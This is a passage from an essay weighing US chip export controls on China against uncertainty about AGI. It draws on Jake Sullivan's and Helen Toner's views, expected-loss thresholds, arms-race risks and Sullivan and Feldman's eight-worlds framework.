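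Sullivan has also treated uncertainty as a reason to hold back. Asked about AI legislation in the United States, he said it was hard to be "too dictating of things in light of the profound uncertainty", and that the government should prepare tools and decide later whether to use them. The same doubts about AI therefore led him to restrict chips for China at once but postpone rules for American developers. He could defend the difference by arguing that officials know roughly what withholding a chip does, but may not know which safety rule would work. That argument depends on differences between the two policies, so uncertainty about AGI does not by itself justify treating them differently.

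The reply succeeds for officials who state their estimates, because critics can then check them. If an official says that controls delay Chinese AI by two years, critics can compare that claim with the gap between American and Chinese models. They can't do this when an official appeals to uncertainty without giving any estimates.

### If the feared loss is an arms race

Precaution can also support selling the chips. Some critics of export controls fear that a hostile race will push the United States and China to build AGI before they can control it, or even lead them to war. They think the controls make these outcomes more likely, because China will see them as an attempt to hold it back and will be less willing to agree to a joint pause.

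In the case where restricting causes a loss of 1 and averts a loss of 4, the controls could also raise the chance of a disaster that would cause a loss of 100 if AGI is near. If they raise that chance by one percentage point, they add an expected loss of 1, so the net loss they avert falls to 3 and the threshold for restricting rises from 20 to 25 per cent. If they raise it by five points, the added expected loss of 5 is greater than the loss they avert, and restricting would be the wrong choice even if AGI were certain to be near. A small chance of a huge loss now counts against the controls, and neither side can measure that chance.

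Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Sullivan for The Cognitive Revolution, compared the controls to the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941, after which Japan attacked while it still had fuel. Sullivan gave several replies:

- People who make this comparison often also say that the controls don't work, and the two claims are in tension.
- China believes that it will make good chips of its own, so it has no reason to lash out.
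- Withholding the most advanced chips and tools is much narrower than cutting off a country's oil.
- China restricts exports of its own, and nobody expects these to drive the United States to war.

The first reply is the weakest, because controls could hurt China badly for several years and still fail in the end, and a government can resent a policy that doesn't work. The comparison between chips and oil also becomes less reassuring the more powerful Sullivan expects AI to be. His last point is better, because the two countries have used export controls against each other for several years, and this has led to bargaining and trade retaliation rather than fighting.

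Even without a war, a careless race remains a worry. Toner doubts that the competition has a finish line. She called it "a pretty risky proposition" to treat it as an obvious winner-take-all race, because this makes dangerous trade-offs look necessary. Sullivan instead proposes "managed competition", in which the two governments compete hard and keep talking about shared risks. He cites the Cold War, when the United States negotiated with the Soviet Union over nuclear weapons while building its own. CoCom's technology controls were also in force throughout those talks, so such controls do not rule out agreements on dangerous weapons.

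Talks between the United States and China on AI have made little progress so far, though the chip controls may not be the main reason. The two governments met in Geneva in 2024, after the first chip rules. Toner said the United States sent technical experts, while China sent specialists on America who knew almost nothing about AI. She blames the lack of progress mostly on the governments' disagreement about what AGI is and whether it is a problem, and on China's habit of suspending talks to extract concessions. If she is right, selling more chips would not have produced a joint pause. But the controls could later become the main obstacle if both governments come to fear AGI and China refuses to accept a limit that leaves it behind.

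### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

Sullivan's *Foreign Affairs* article with Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who had built AI systems for the US government, proposes a way to choose policies without betting on a single forecast. The full text also appears as Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They ask three questions. Will AI progress towards superintelligence, or reach a limit for a long time and remain uneven? Will breakthroughs be hard or easy to copy? Is China racing to build the most advanced AI, or concentrating on using and imitating it? Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds:

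| World | Superintelligence achievable | Catching up | China racing | Advice on export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Hard | Yes | Tighten them "to the limits of enforceability" across the whole chip supply chain |
| Two | Yes | Hard | No | None specific; protect model weights, compute and key staff |
| Three | Yes | Easy | Yes | Useless if China has good chips of its own; otherwise they can buy some time |
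| Four | Yes | Easy | No | None specific; decide how to use a brief lead |
| Five | No | Hard | Yes | Keep them to slow China, without hindering American sales elsewhere |
| Six | No | Hard | No | None specific; keep critical parts of the AI industry at home |
| Seven | No | Easy | Yes | Less useful, and possibly harmful in extreme cases |
| Eight | No | Easy | No | None specific; spread American systems abroad |

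Sullivan and Feldman thus recommend the tightest controls in only one world out of eight. They give explicit advice on controls only where China is racing, and they clearly favour them in Worlds One and Five, where catching up is hard. The prospect of superintelligence affects how strict the controls should be, but not whether to have them. The threshold calculation did not reflect this, because it made the whole decision depend on the probability of AGI.

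They don't give probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that the three questions are independent, and that there is a 40 per cent chance that catching up is hard, a 70 per cent chance that China is racing and a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence is achievable. Worlds One and Five, in which catching up is hard and China is racing, then have a combined probability of 28 per cent. World One, in which superintelligence is also achievable, has a probability of 8.4 per cent. Doubling the chance of superintelligence doubles the probability of World One but leaves the combined probability at 28 per cent. An official who wants to know whether controls are worthwhile should therefore put at least as much effort into finding out how easily Chinese developers can catch up as into finding out whether superintelligence is achievable.

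Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to start with the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and hedge against the worst of the others, especially World One. They prefer policies that work in many worlds or that the government can reverse. The priorities they expect to hold across most worlds are computing power, energy, research, skilled people, manufacturing, safety and work with allies. Export controls are not on that list, but Sullivan and Feldman say that controls, by holding back competitors, have indirectly raised the value of American and allied AI companies and steered private investment towards them. Those gains would offset some of the lost chip sales.

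This approach is a better guide than alarm about uncertainty, because it makes officials say which future they are assuming and what would change their minds. Its main difficulty is that the policy can affect which future comes about. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that tighter controls make catching up harder, and that China's decision to race depends partly on how hard it expects catching up to be. If China had been content to imitate, officials who tighten controls because they fear World One could help create it by persuading China that it must build everything itself.

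They want intelligence agencies to watch for signs of which world is emerging. The signs on superintelligence have changed quickly because AI progress accelerated in 2026. Chinese models trail by four to nine months, and it is unclear how hard that gap would be to close. China's intentions are the hardest to judge. Toner cited two of CSET's China specialists, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who found that Beijing is pursuing AGI as well as its "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through industry. Official documents are ambiguous because Chinese uses the same term for AGI and for ordinary general-purpose AI. Toner doubts that China's leaders believe in AGI as firmly as the leading American companies do.

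The H200s stuck in Hong Kong are just as ambiguous as evidence of whether China is racing to build superintelligence. A government trying to build it within two or three years would be unlikely to leave so many good chips in storage, so China may not be racing. Or it may expect a longer race and be refusing the chips to protect its own chipmakers, in which case American chip controls would have less effect on its timetable.
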